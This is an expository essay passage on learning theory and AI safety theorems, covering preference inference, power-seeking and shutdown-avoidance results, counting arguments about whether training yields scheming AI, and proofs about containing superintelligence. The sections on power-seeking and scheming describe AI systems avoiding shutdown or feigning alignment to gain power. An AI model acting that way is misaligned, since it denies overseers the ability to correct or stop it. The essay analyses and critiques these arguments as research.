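Sterkenburg and Grünwald also draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who argued that Hume got the quantifiers in the wrong order. Every inductive inference needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one, such as "nature is uniform". A doctor reading a scan and an engineer forecasting demand can each rely on local assumptions and defend them separately. Those assumptions need support too, so the justification becomes an endless chain instead of a circle. That may be no better logically, but it is closer to how people argue about whether to trust a forecast.

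### Guarantees relative to a model

Many standard learning methods take two inputs, the data and a model, which here means a set of candidate classifiers that the user supplies. One such method, empirical risk minimisation, picks the candidate with the fewest errors on the training data. Suppose the $n$ examples are independent draws from some fixed distribution, and the set $\mathcal F$ of candidates is finite. Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that the method's expected error then exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

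$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal F|}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 examples and a million candidates, this is 2.6 percentage points. A trillion candidates would raise it only to 3.7. The guarantee holds for every distribution, so it doesn't require the world to have structure that makes learning easier.

The reverse method picks the candidate with the most training errors, and by the same mathematics it comes within 2.6 points of the worst candidate. Wolpert used reversals like this to illustrate the theorems. He argued that cross-validation, which chooses the method that does best on held-out data, is no more justified than choosing the method that does worst. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that the reversed methods have no comparable guarantee in their favour, and they can't imagine what one would look like.

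These guarantees are consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems. When there are very many possible inputs, almost every function disagrees with each of the million candidates on about half of those inputs, so the best candidate is almost as bad as the worst. Both guarantees still hold, but they are useful only if the set contains a good candidate, and the user can't learn from them which set to supply.

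Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with their nineteen-number example, where both $f(x)=x$ and an odd-looking cubic fit the three observations. Consider two sets of candidates:

$$\{a_1x+a_0\}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\{x^3-4x^2+a_1x+a_0\},$$

with remainders taken after division by 19. Each has $19^2=361$ members, so the guarantee is identical. The straight line is in one set and the cubic in the other. The second set looks contrived, but nothing in the guarantee penalises it for that. In the terms of *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023), a method can have a justification relative to a model, but no model has an absolute one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this, and say that anyone who keeps asking why a model is appropriate soon leaves machine learning and arrives at Hume's original problem.

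### Favouring what is accessible

Calling the straight lines simpler doesn't help much, because the cubic would be simpler in a language with a one-character command for it. Any probability distribution over hypotheses corresponds to some code in which the more likely hypotheses have shorter descriptions.

Ebtekar and colleagues therefore propose favouring what is accessible from the learner's "information vantage point", meaning all the information it already has. Information is accessible if a short pointer leads to it from that vantage point. Someone with an internet connection needs only one line of text to fetch *Hamlet*, while someone without the play or any way to look it up would need the whole text. Next year's sporting results are inaccessible to everyone.

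The formal version builds on Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It averages the predictions of all programs, and each additional bit of program length halves a program's weight. A predictor's loss is the sum of $-\log_2$ of the probabilities it gave to what happened. If a program has a weight of $2^{-20}$, the average's loss exceeds that program's by at most 20 bits, however long the sequence, because the average gives the whole sequence at least $2^{-20}$ times the probability that the program gives it.

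Ebtekar and colleagues let the programs consult a library $q$ that holds the learner's existing information. For any data $x$ and any rival predictor with code $p$, they prove that

$$\text{loss of the average}-\text{loss of the rival}\ \le\ I^q(p:x)+\text{constant},$$

where $I^q(p:x)$ is the number of bits that $p$ saves in describing $x$ for someone who already has $q$. A rival can win by a wide margin only if its code contains information about the data that isn't in the library. They also prove that no short program can create such information. In the nineteen-number example, a short program can settle on the straight line after the first observation. To settle on the cubic that early, a program would have to contain the equivalent of the other observations already.

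This answer differs in kind from that of Goldblum and colleagues. It doesn't imply that the world is simple or that the average will predict well. If the data are coin tosses, the average will predict badly, and so will every other method people could have used.

One of Sterkenburg's objections to Solomonoff induction as an ideal is that it is not computable. For any predictor that a computer can run, a simple procedure generates a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gave a probability of one half or less. The predictor never learns the pattern, although another program predicts it perfectly. Every method that people can use therefore lacks the property that made Solomonoff induction attractive.

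It also doesn't help much to call a practical method an approximation of Solomonoff induction. Solomonoff induction comes in infinitely many versions, one for each choice of universal machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. Sterkenburg points out that for any practical method, one can choose a machine and cut-offs under which it counts as an approximation. The networks that Mingard, Rees and colleagues studied have a specific, measured bias that resembles one compression method. If this criticism is right, the finding is interesting in itself, but linking it to a universal standard of simplicity adds nothing. It is more useful to ask which data suit that bias.

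The library deals with part of this, because it already contains any more suitable machine the learner has access to, and a short pointer is enough to use it. But Ebtekar and colleagues concede that any computable predictor may fall infinitely far behind a rival that takes about the same time to run. They offer their result as a baseline for judging real systems, and it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular network.

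### Where simplicity picks the wrong answer

In most prediction problems, further data can show that a simple hypothesis is wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a problem where this never happens. An observer watches a person and tries to infer what the person wants. Because people make systematic mistakes, the observer has to infer a reward function $R$, which represents the person's goals, together with a "planner" $p$, which turns goals into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi=p(R)$.

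To rule out any shortage of data, suppose the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Many pairs of planner and reward still fit. Take someone who sets an alarm for seven and then presses the snooze button:

| Pair | Planner | Reward | Resulting picture of the sleeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(p,R)$ | Often gives in to immediate comfort | Getting up at seven | Wants to get up, but lapses |
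| $(p_\pi,0)$ | Produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward | Zero for everything | Wants nothing |
| $(p_g,R_\pi)$ | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Wants to press snooze, and is perfectly rational |
| $(-p_g,-R_\pi)$ | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Hates pressing snooze, and always does the most hated thing |
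| $(-p,-R)$ | Acts as $p$ would if the reward had the opposite sign | The negative of getting up at seven | Wants to stay in bed, but plans as if the aim were to get up |

The last pair fits because the two minus signs cancel.

Preferring short programs doesn't eliminate the absurd pairs. Adding one short step, which applies the planner to the reward, turns a program for any fitting pair into a program for the policy. So no fitting pair can have a program much shorter than the policy's shortest program. The three pairs in the middle of the table each take a few short steps to build from the policy, so their shortest programs are close to that minimum. The reversed pair differs from the sensible one only by its two minus signs, so their shortest programs are about equally long.

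These results assume a programming language in which the steps are short, since one could always design a language that favoured the sensible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible pair is longer than the absurd ones because it has to include the strength of each bias, for example that irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The problem of the reversed pair doesn't depend on this conjecture.

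Counting running time as well as program length doesn't help, because the absurd pairs can be rewritten to run almost as fast as the policy itself. Requiring planner and reward to be about equally complex excludes the three absurd pairs in their pure form, but using the "wants nothing" pair in some situations and the "perfectly rational" pair in others can divide the complexity between planner and reward in any proportion.

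More background information wouldn't settle the matter either. A library full of novels and biographies would make the sensible pair much shorter to describe. But the argument about the minimum applies whatever is in the library, so the descriptions of the absurd pairs would still be at most slightly longer than the shortest one. At best, the library could bring the sensible pair close to a tie with them.

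A follow-up post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, compares this with physics. If two theories make exactly the same predictions, no data will ever favour one of them, but either works equally well for prediction. With preferences the choice matters, because a machine may act on its conclusion. A machine that accepted the reversed pair would work to keep the sleeper in bed. Armstrong and Mindermann note that for any policy the machine might follow, there is some reward function, consistent with everything observed, on which the policy falls short of the best result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

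To break the tie, the observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The usual one is that people are "noisily rational", meaning they choose better actions more often. This rules out the reversed pair, but it fails when someone makes the same mistake repeatedly, because the mistake then looks like a preference. Other researchers have built in particular biases, such as short-sighted planning. Armstrong and Mindermann think more highly of a method that starts from noisy rationality and then adjusts the planner to fit a person's systematic errors. They also infer, from how often people agree about one another's motives and mistakes, that people share normative assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone.

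Another possibility is to look at how a decision is made as well as at the decision itself. In the paper's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. Bob bets confidently and Alice calls, which is consistent with two opposite goals. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that she will probably lose.

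If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she calls when those chances are above one half or below it. Even then, we would be assuming that a variable called "cards" actually represents the cards. A brain has no variable names, so someone would first have to work out what its internal states represent.

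## Theorems about every environment and about most reward functions

Doing well in every environment is much harder than it sounds because an agent's mistakes can be permanent. A learner that predicts labels, by contrast, can get one wrong and still get the next one right.

An agent is in a corridor with two identical doors. One leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. The other leads to a cell that gives no reward and has no way out. The corridor gives a reward of 1/2 at every step. The cell is on the left in one possible environment and on the right in the other, and the agent starts with the same information in both. If it opens the left door with probability $p$ and the right door otherwise, it ends up in the cell with probability $p$ in the first environment and $1-p$ in the second, and at least one of these probabilities is 1/2 or more. If it stays in the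 corridor, it is safe but never learns which door it should have opened. So no single policy is optimal in both environments, although each has an optimal policy.

### Agents that must try everything

Asymptotic optimality is a weaker standard, requiring only that an agent eventually does as well as any agent could from the position it has reached. An agent locked in the cell meets this standard, because no agent could get more reward there.

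Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show that even this standard is dangerous if it has to hold in every computable environment, meaning one whose probabilities a program can calculate. With probability 1, an agent that meets it ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated". Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the theorem's one condition on the true environment, the No Heaven Assumption, is that no course of action leads to near-maximal reward for ever.

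Suppose the agent has taken some action, say pressing a red button, five times. The proof considers a second environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the sixth press, after which every reward is maximal. This environment is computable and fits everything the agent has seen. If the agent never pressed the button again, it would forever fall short of the best possible reward in that environment, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. It must therefore press a sixth time, and by the same argument a seventh. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent tries every computable course of action infinitely often, in every recognisable kind of situation that keeps coming up.

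Suppose one of those courses of action destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$ each time. The chance of surviving $k$ attempts is then at most $(1-\varepsilon)^k$, which approaches zero as $k$ grows. With $\varepsilon$ at one in a thousand, the chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is about one in 22,000. The agent escapes this only if it stops having opportunities to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. That is no loss for a chess program, but a person or an autopilot that couldn't destroy itself would have lost most of its ability to act.

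The failing case here is the environment in which the sixth press of the button brings permanent bliss. The theorem is relevant even though no real agent will meet that environment, because guarding against missing the bliss requires the agent to press the button in the true environment, where the button may be lethal. A designer can avoid the result by not demanding the guarantee. The theorem also puts no limit on how long the agent survives before it is destroyed, so an agent to which it applies could still last longer than anyone needs it.

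One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, and so accepted that he might be missing something wonderful.

### Prior knowledge, mentors and recoverable mistakes

An agent with prior beliefs about its environment can decide, as that child did, that an experiment isn't worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent believes there is an even chance that this step never comes. The agent values rewards 10 per cent less for each step it has to wait. At the start, the uncertain action is worth trying once because it has a one-in-four chance of giving a reward immediately. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never give a reward rises to 102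 in 103. One more attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, compared with 0.5 for the safe action, so the agent stops exploring. If the uncertain action starts giving rewards at step 10,000, the agent never finds out. The agent isn't asymptotically optimal, but its behaviour is sensible given its beliefs.

A mentor who knows the building could settle the two-door problem by opening one door. Cohen and colleagues design an idealised agent, Mentee, that never explores on its own. It lets the mentor choose the next action when it expects to learn enough from this, and otherwise takes the action that looks best given its current beliefs. They prove that Mentee eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero. The mentor doesn't have to be good at the task, but must be trusted not to do anything disastrous. Only Mentee's exploration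 is safe, because it can still walk into a trap while pursuing reward if its beliefs are wrong.

They also tested Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid where each square had a one-in-five chance of holding a trap. An agent that fell into a trap lost 30 points at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulated runs, Mentee did better than its mentor and better than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps.

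The remaining option is to consider only environments without traps. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards, assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, so every mistake is recoverable. A simulator that restarts after each crash has this property by design, and an agent trained in one can try both doors any number of times. Outside the simulator the assumption may fail, and Cohen and colleagues warn that the consequences are worse than for most simplifications. An algorithm designed for one kind of random noise often does only slightly worse with another kind, but an algorithm that ignores the possibility of irreversible mistakes may make one. They compare environments without traps to the surroundings parents arrange for a child, where the child might break an arm but not a neck.

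### Agents that are competent at every goal

Some theorems have a "for all" in the premise. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent is competent at every goal in a large class, its choices determine a predictive model of its environment. Long-range competence is therefore impossible without such a model. The theorem assumes that the environment is finite and fully visible to the agent, that its probabilities don't change, and that the agent can reach every state from every other, which rules out traps.

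The goals are sequences of up to $n$ sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a set series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The agent counts as competent if, on every such goal, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. Let $P$ be the true probability that a given action leads from one state to another, and $\hat P$ the estimate that one can calculate from the agent's choices. Then

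$$|\hat P-P|\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If an agent is at least half as successful as the best possible one on all goals of up to 101 steps, this determines the probability of a fifty-fifty transition to within 0.1. For a transition that happens one time in a thousand, the error bound is about 0.006, six times the probability. A competent agent might therefore know almost nothing about rare events, including rare disasters.

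One can infer the agent's model by offering it choices between two goals. Suppose pressing a switch lights a lamp with some unknown probability. The agent can aim for "at most 30 lights in 100 presses" or for "more than 30", and must show which it chose by its first action. A competent agent picks the more likely outcome. Repeating the choice with different numbers in place of 30 reveals the number at which the agent changes its aim, which is close to 100 times the true probability that the lamp lights.

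The proof needs only $n$ suitable goals of this kind, so the premise could be much weaker. Goals that must come true immediately after the first action are not enough. Richens and colleagues consider short-sighted agents that have only such goals, and these agents can be optimal at all of them without their choices putting any useful bound on the transition probabilities. Similarly, a robot that is reliable at a few short errands may have no model of the building it works in.

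Real agents tend to be good at some long tasks and hopeless at others, which violates the premise. To test this case, Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal length they tested, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the bound guaranteed nothing. The models recovered from the agents' choices were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This suggests that good average performance may be enough to recover an accurate model, at least in a small environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theory and includes a proof that less general agents also contain enough information to compute a model.

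"Contain" here means only that someone could calculate a model from the agent's choices. The theorem doesn't show that the agent uses one when it plans. "World model" is also a loose term. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), people use it for video generators and learned simulators as well as models that predict the effects of actions.

### What is optimal for most reward functions

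Other theorems cover "most" cases rather than all. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies which actions are best for most reward functions in a given environment. The paper takes a reward function and reassigns its rewards to different states in every possible way. The resulting set of reward functions, called the orbit, is closed under permutation, like the sets in the sharpened no-free-lunch theorem.

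Suppose a robot can either switch itself off for good or stay on and settle in room A or room B. It maximises its average reward over the long run, so only the place where it ends up matters. If the three rewards are 1, 2 and 3, the orbit has six members:

| Off | Room A | Room B | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Room A |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Room A |
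| 2 | 1 | 3 | Room B |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Room B |

Switching off is best in two of the six rows. In each of those two, swapping the reward for "Off" with the reward for either room gives a row in which staying on is best. The swaps produce four such rows, all different. With nine rooms instead of two, and ten different rewards, switching off would be best for only one in ten members of the orbit.

Turner and colleagues prove general versions of this for finite environments that the agent can fully observe. In Pac-Man, for instance, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of outcomes open. Staying alive is therefore best under most reward functions, although few of them resemble the game's own scoring. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and show that keeping options open usually gives the agent more power.

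"Most" here means most members of each orbit, with every member counted equally. Turner and colleagues point out that some members may be likelier than others in practice, because designers try to choose good reward functions. If the robot's owner wants it to switch off and gives "Off" a reward of 3, the four rows in which it stays on don't affect what it will do. Turner and colleagues add that it may still be hard to specify a reward function that doesn't make seeking power worthwhile.

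*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) dropped the requirement that the agent be optimal. It requires only that the decision-making process be "retargetable", which roughly means that swapping the rewards of different outcomes can switch its choice from one outcome to another. Many imperfect ways of making decisions have this property.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but concludes that it may not help much in predicting what an agent will do. Often none of an agent's options gives it clearly more power than the others, so the claim doesn't help predict which one it will choose. The claim is more useful for prediction when an agent has a chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

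Turner now opposes using the theorems to predict what trained networks will do. Reward determines how strongly training adjusts a network's parameters after each action, and a network trained this way need not have reward as its goal. Turner also came to accept an objection he had at first resisted, that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would need unlimited computation and is a poor guide to real systems. He still thinks the theorems are informative about an agent that chooses its actions according to how well they serve a goal of its own.

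### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to bring the theorem closer to training. They assume the agent learns a goal that may differ from the reward it was trained on. This goal could be any reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's behaviour fits both "reach the coin" and "reach the end". When the coin is somewhere else, an agent that learned to reach the end runs past it.

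They then place the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. No state from training is reachable from there, so the training data don't constrain the rewards of the states ahead. Swapping those rewards therefore turns one compatible goal into another, as in the table. If carrying on gives access to $n$ states that the agent can keep returning to, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. With nine such states, that is at least nine in ten.

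The proof also requires that the agent gives enough weight to later rewards and that no reward is negative. If every step had a negative reward, the agent might get the highest total reward by shutting down.

Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks a compatible goal uniformly at random, which lets them go from a claim about most compatible goals to the conclusion that the agent will probably avoid shutdown. They list this among the assumptions they would like others to investigate. The no-free-lunch theorems similarly give equal weight to every possibility the data leave open.

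### Whether training picks goals in the way the theorems count them

Some arguments about scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to gain power for other ends, use a similar count. The researcher Joe Carlsmith argued in a report that a schemer could have almost any long-term goal and still get high reward in training, since behaving well would help it reach that goal later. A system that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to get equally high reward. In this sense there are "more" possible schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

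Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalise. Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. There are 19,999 possible sums, so the average function that fits those 992 pairs is right on only one in 19,999 of the others. Trained networks nevertheless do well on pairs they haven't seen.

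Bad networks, which fit the training data but do poorly on new examples, do exist. Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained such networks. These networks fit the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53 per cent on new examples, where guessing would score 50 and an ordinarily trained network scored 98.5. Many of them had parameters close to those of the good network, but ordinary training didn't end up at any of them. Belrose and Pope conclude that treating all possible outcomes of training as equally likely is a mistake, and they put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

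Several people replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted parameter settings instead. Training adjusts a network's parameters, and experiments by Mingard, Rees and colleagues suggest that far more parameter settings produce a simple function than a complicated one. A count of parameter settings would therefore predict that networks generalise. It might also predict scheming, but nobody knows how to do that count for a large network. Turner agrees that parameter settings are the better thing to count, but for this reason gives the argument almost no weight.

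In a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes argues that counting and simplicity arguments are equivalent. A short specification leaves the rest of a program free to vary, so many programs satisfy it. For example, "the goal is", followed by anything, is a shorter specification than "the goal is helpfulness", and most ways of completing it are bad. Byrnes limits the argument to systems already capable of deceiving people and planning far ahead. He agrees that counting adds negligible evidence if scheming is unlikely for other reasons.

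Carlsmith defends a looser version of the argument, which he admits isn't very principled. If all we know about Bob is that he ate out in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian, we can reasonably guess that he ate Chinese food. Learning that Bob chose golf in a city with many more cinemas than golf courses wouldn't change that guess much, but evidence about his taste in food would. Carlsmith likewise accepts that evidence about which goals training favours could quickly outweigh a guess based on counting possible goals.

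The count also depends on how one describes the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a point along a random radius and draws the chord through it perpendicular to that radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random within the circle. "Random chord" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how the chord is chosen, and the same is true of "random goal".

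One commenter objected that almost any way of drawing goals will rarely produce friendly ones unless somebody builds in a lot of specific information. The post's author compared this to the evolution of legs. Hardly any of the possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet natural selection produces legs easily. Nobody knows whether a training process that reliably produces harmless goals would be as easy to find. The author allows that counting goals provides some evidence, but thinks a count should carry less weight the further it is from how people actually train these systems.

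CoinRun gives some direct evidence about which policies training selects. According to another comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, moving the coin in just a couple of per cent of training episodes was enough to make the agent go for the coin instead of the end of the level. Vastly many other policies would have fitted the altered training equally well. Byrnes answers that this agent is too simple to scheme, and that a system that could scheme would collect the coin wherever it was during training, whatever its goal, so moving the coin wouldn't reveal that goal.

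## Rice's theorem and the proof that superintelligence cannot be contained

If an AI system's behaviour in training doesn't reveal what it will do later, its developers could try to work this out from its program. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits what any automatic method can determine this way. It concerns behavioural properties, which depend only on what output a program gives for each input, if it gives one at all. Examples are "answers 7 when given 3" and "never prints a password". According to the theorem, no program can decide for every program whether that program has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

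### The proof by reduction

A checker for any such property could be used to solve the halting problem. Consider a program that runs for ever on every input and never outputs anything. We can assume that it lacks the property, because a checker for a property is also a checker for its opposite. Some other program, `q`, has the property. Now take any program `M` and any input `w`, and write a new program:

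```
def combined(y):
    M(w)           # run M on w and ignore the result
    return q(y)
```

If `M` halts on `w`, the new program gives the same outputs as `q`, so it has the property. If `M` never halts on `w`, the new program never reaches its last line, so it behaves like the program that runs forever and lacks the property. We can therefore learn whether `M` halts on `w` from the checker's answer about the new program. A computer can write out the new program for any `M` and `w` by pasting in their text, without running the result. A checker that was right about every program would therefore decide the halting problem, which is impossible.

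In questions about safety, `q` does something forbidden, such as opening the safe in Pérez-Acle's example. No procedure can approve all the safe programs and no unsafe ones, but anyone who runs an unsafe program will eventually see it open the safe. Secrecy is even harder to check, as when a program must publish the same report whichever of two secrets it receives. No procedure can reliably confirm even that a program leaks its secret, because a report that has stopped short looks the same as one that is slow to continue.

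### Properties of the text and limited runs

Rice's theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as its length or whether it contains a certain command. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) gives the example of how many internal states a Turing machine has. Some machines have ten states and others don't, but a checker can tell which do by counting the states.

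A property can depend on a program's text and still be undecidable. Fox's example is "has $n$ states and halts on every input". If a checker could decide this for every machine and every $n$, we could count a machine's states, run the checker on the machine with that number, and learn whether the machine halts on every input. No program can decide this for all machines.

Whether a program opens the safe within its first million steps is decidable, because a checker can run it for a million steps and see whether it does. Rice's theorem doesn't cover this property, since two programs can give the same outputs at different speeds. But Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right about the first $T$ steps must take nearly $T$ steps on some program, so checking a year of operation could take about a year.

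### How the containment proof works

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), is the best-known application of these ideas to AI. The paper assumes a definition of harm to humans precise enough for a program to use. It defines a superintelligent machine as one that runs a program $R$ on the state of the world, $D$, and acts on the world according to the output. The machine is containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when running $R$ on $D$ would harm humans, and allows it to act otherwise.

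The control strategy relies on a function $\text{Harm}(R,D)$, which has to answer "true" if running $R$ on $D$ would harm humans and "false" if it wouldn't. To show that no program can compute this function, Alfonseca and colleagues define a program called HaltHarm. It takes a Turing machine $T$ and an input $I$, runs $T$ on $I$ in isolation from the outside world, and then harms humans. It gets to the harmful part only if $T$ halts, so

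$$\text{Harm}\big(\text{HaltHarm},(T,I)\big)=\text{true}\iff T\text{ halts on }I.$$

A program that computed Harm correctly in every case could be used to solve the halting problem. The proof of this is correct and uses the same reduction as the proof of Rice's theorem.

The result so far covers all programs and is not specific to superintelligent ones, so Alfonseca and colleagues add an assumption. Because $R$ and the world are "arbitrarily complex", $R$ must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any other Turing machine from a description of it. The possible states of the world must include every input a universal machine could receive, and the language of $R$ must contain a command that harms humans. They infer that a superintelligent machine is, for their purposes, a superset of the Turing machines, and conclude that the containment problem is incomputable.

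### Being able to run every program

The argument relies on the word "superset" to get from all programs to a single machine, but a machine that can run every program is still only one program. Such a machine could accept a description of any program, run it in isolation for as long as it takes, and print "done" if the program finishes. Its programming language includes a command that harms humans, but the machine only executes that command inside the isolated simulation. This machine satisfies the assumption, yet a checker that always answers "harmless" is right about it on every input. The machine isn't intelligent, but the proof doesn't use any feature of intelligence beyond the assumption.

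Undecidability can apply to a single fixed program, not just to the set of all programs. HaltHarm is one fixed program, and no checker can be right about it for every input. If a superintelligence would run any computation it came across and then do harm if the computation finished, no checker could predict its harmful actions in every case. But the assumption is only that the machine can run any computation and a harmful command, not that its use of the command depends on how the computation turns out.

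The definition of containment is also very demanding. A strategy that keeps the machine locked up for ever doesn't count, and neither does one that stops every harmful action but occasionally blocks a harmless one. Even if the proof worked for a particular machine, it would leave room for a conservative checker, which accepts some false alarms in order never to approve anything harmful. In the case of HaltHarm, the false alarms cost nothing. It is harmless only when it runs for ever, and then it never produces anything useful. (A version that did useful work while it waited would be a real loss.)

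Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people use smartphones every day without any proof that opening an app won't start a nuclear war, confident that they aren't in one of the "troublesome cases". They doubt that this confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, partly because machine learning makes a system's eventual behaviour harder to foresee. That concern is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. They also say that formal verification (proving mathematically that a program does what it should) can't help with superintelligence because it works only for highly restricted programs and inputs.

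Alfonseca and colleagues also claim that we might not even be able to tell when a superintelligence has arrived. To support this, they state Rice's theorem for "any non-trivial property" of a Turing machine, leaving out the theorem's restriction to properties of behaviour. Fox objects that intelligence probably isn't a purely behavioural property. A version of ChatGPT that took a year over each reply would seem much less intelligent, even if the replies were the same. If intelligence depends partly on speed, Rice's theorem alone can't show that it is undecidable. This doesn't make intelligence decidable, as the example of counting states shows, and Fox leaves the question open.

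### The reply from CSER

Many news reports presented the paper as showing that nobody can design complex AI without unintended consequences. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge published a reply, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It points out that a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, whereas engineers study particular ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

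CSER also responds to the assumption about running arbitrary programs, arguing that designers could build an AI system that doesn't run them. Even a system that surpassed people at every task they routinely face wouldn't need to. It would choose programs that were likely to finish and to help with its work. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. CSER replies that people are still predictable in principle, because they have reasons for the procedures they carry out.

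The reply covers only what is possible in principle. CSER accepts that complex programs can have unintended consequences and considers this a great potential source of risk.

### Agents that write and run code

CSER wrote its reply in 2021. AI agents now routinely write and run programs, and some modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Gödel Agent, which replaces parts of its own code while running, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools as it works on software problems. Nobody examines all of this code before it runs, so these agents come much closer to the 2021 assumption than the programs CSER had in mind.

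A coding agent can act as HaltHarm just by following instructions. Suppose a user gives it a script and asks it to delete a folder once the script finishes. If deleting the folder counts as harm, the agent will do harm if and only if the script halts. CSER's point about reasons applies to code that an agent writes for its own purposes, which will usually be meant to finish. It is less reassuring for code from other people, who may want to cause trouble.

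But designers can prevent this harm without predicting what the script will do. HaltHarm is dangerous only because it can carry out the harmful command after the unpredictable computation. If the agent works on an isolated computer with no access to the folder, it can't delete the folder, whether or not the script finishes. This depends on the isolation working, which is a question about one particular piece of software. A useful agent also needs access to something, and it may be able to do harm with that access.

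### Machines that always halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose building AI systems that are certain to halt. They accept that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned (does what its designers intend). But designers can start from a few components with proven properties and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties. This yields infinitely many systems that are aligned by construction.

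If we have a "judge", a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input, then the alignment of an ordinary neural network is decidable. The network performs a fixed number of operations on each input, so it always halts. If its inputs are $L$ bits long, one could in principle run it on all $2^L$ of them and apply the judge to each result. In practice, there can be far too many inputs to check. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the size used in CIFAR-10, takes 24,576 bits, so there are about $10^{7398}$ possible images.

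An option that requires less work is to run the judge on each output as it is produced and replace any output it rejects with a standard acceptable one. This works for any system that is certain to halt. The filtered system produces only outputs that the judge accepts, though it may be slower and less useful than the original. The filter lets through any harmful output that the judge accepts, and Melo and colleagues regard defining the judge as the main practical difficulty.

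Loops can remove the guarantee that a system will halt. A language model writes text one piece at a time until it produces an end marker. It isn't guaranteed to produce one, so operators cap the number of steps. An agent calls such a model repeatedly, and this outer loop may have no cap. One technique for making models reason longer adds the word "Wait" whenever the model is about to stop. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that covers the whole agent, or a built-in mechanism that forces it into a final state after a certain number of steps.

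They also suggest subtracting from the agent's reward a penalty that grows over time until it exceeds any reward the agent could gain. This is a weaker safeguard than a counter, because the agent will stop only if it chooses its actions to maximise reward minus penalty, and training it on that quantity doesn't ensure that it does.

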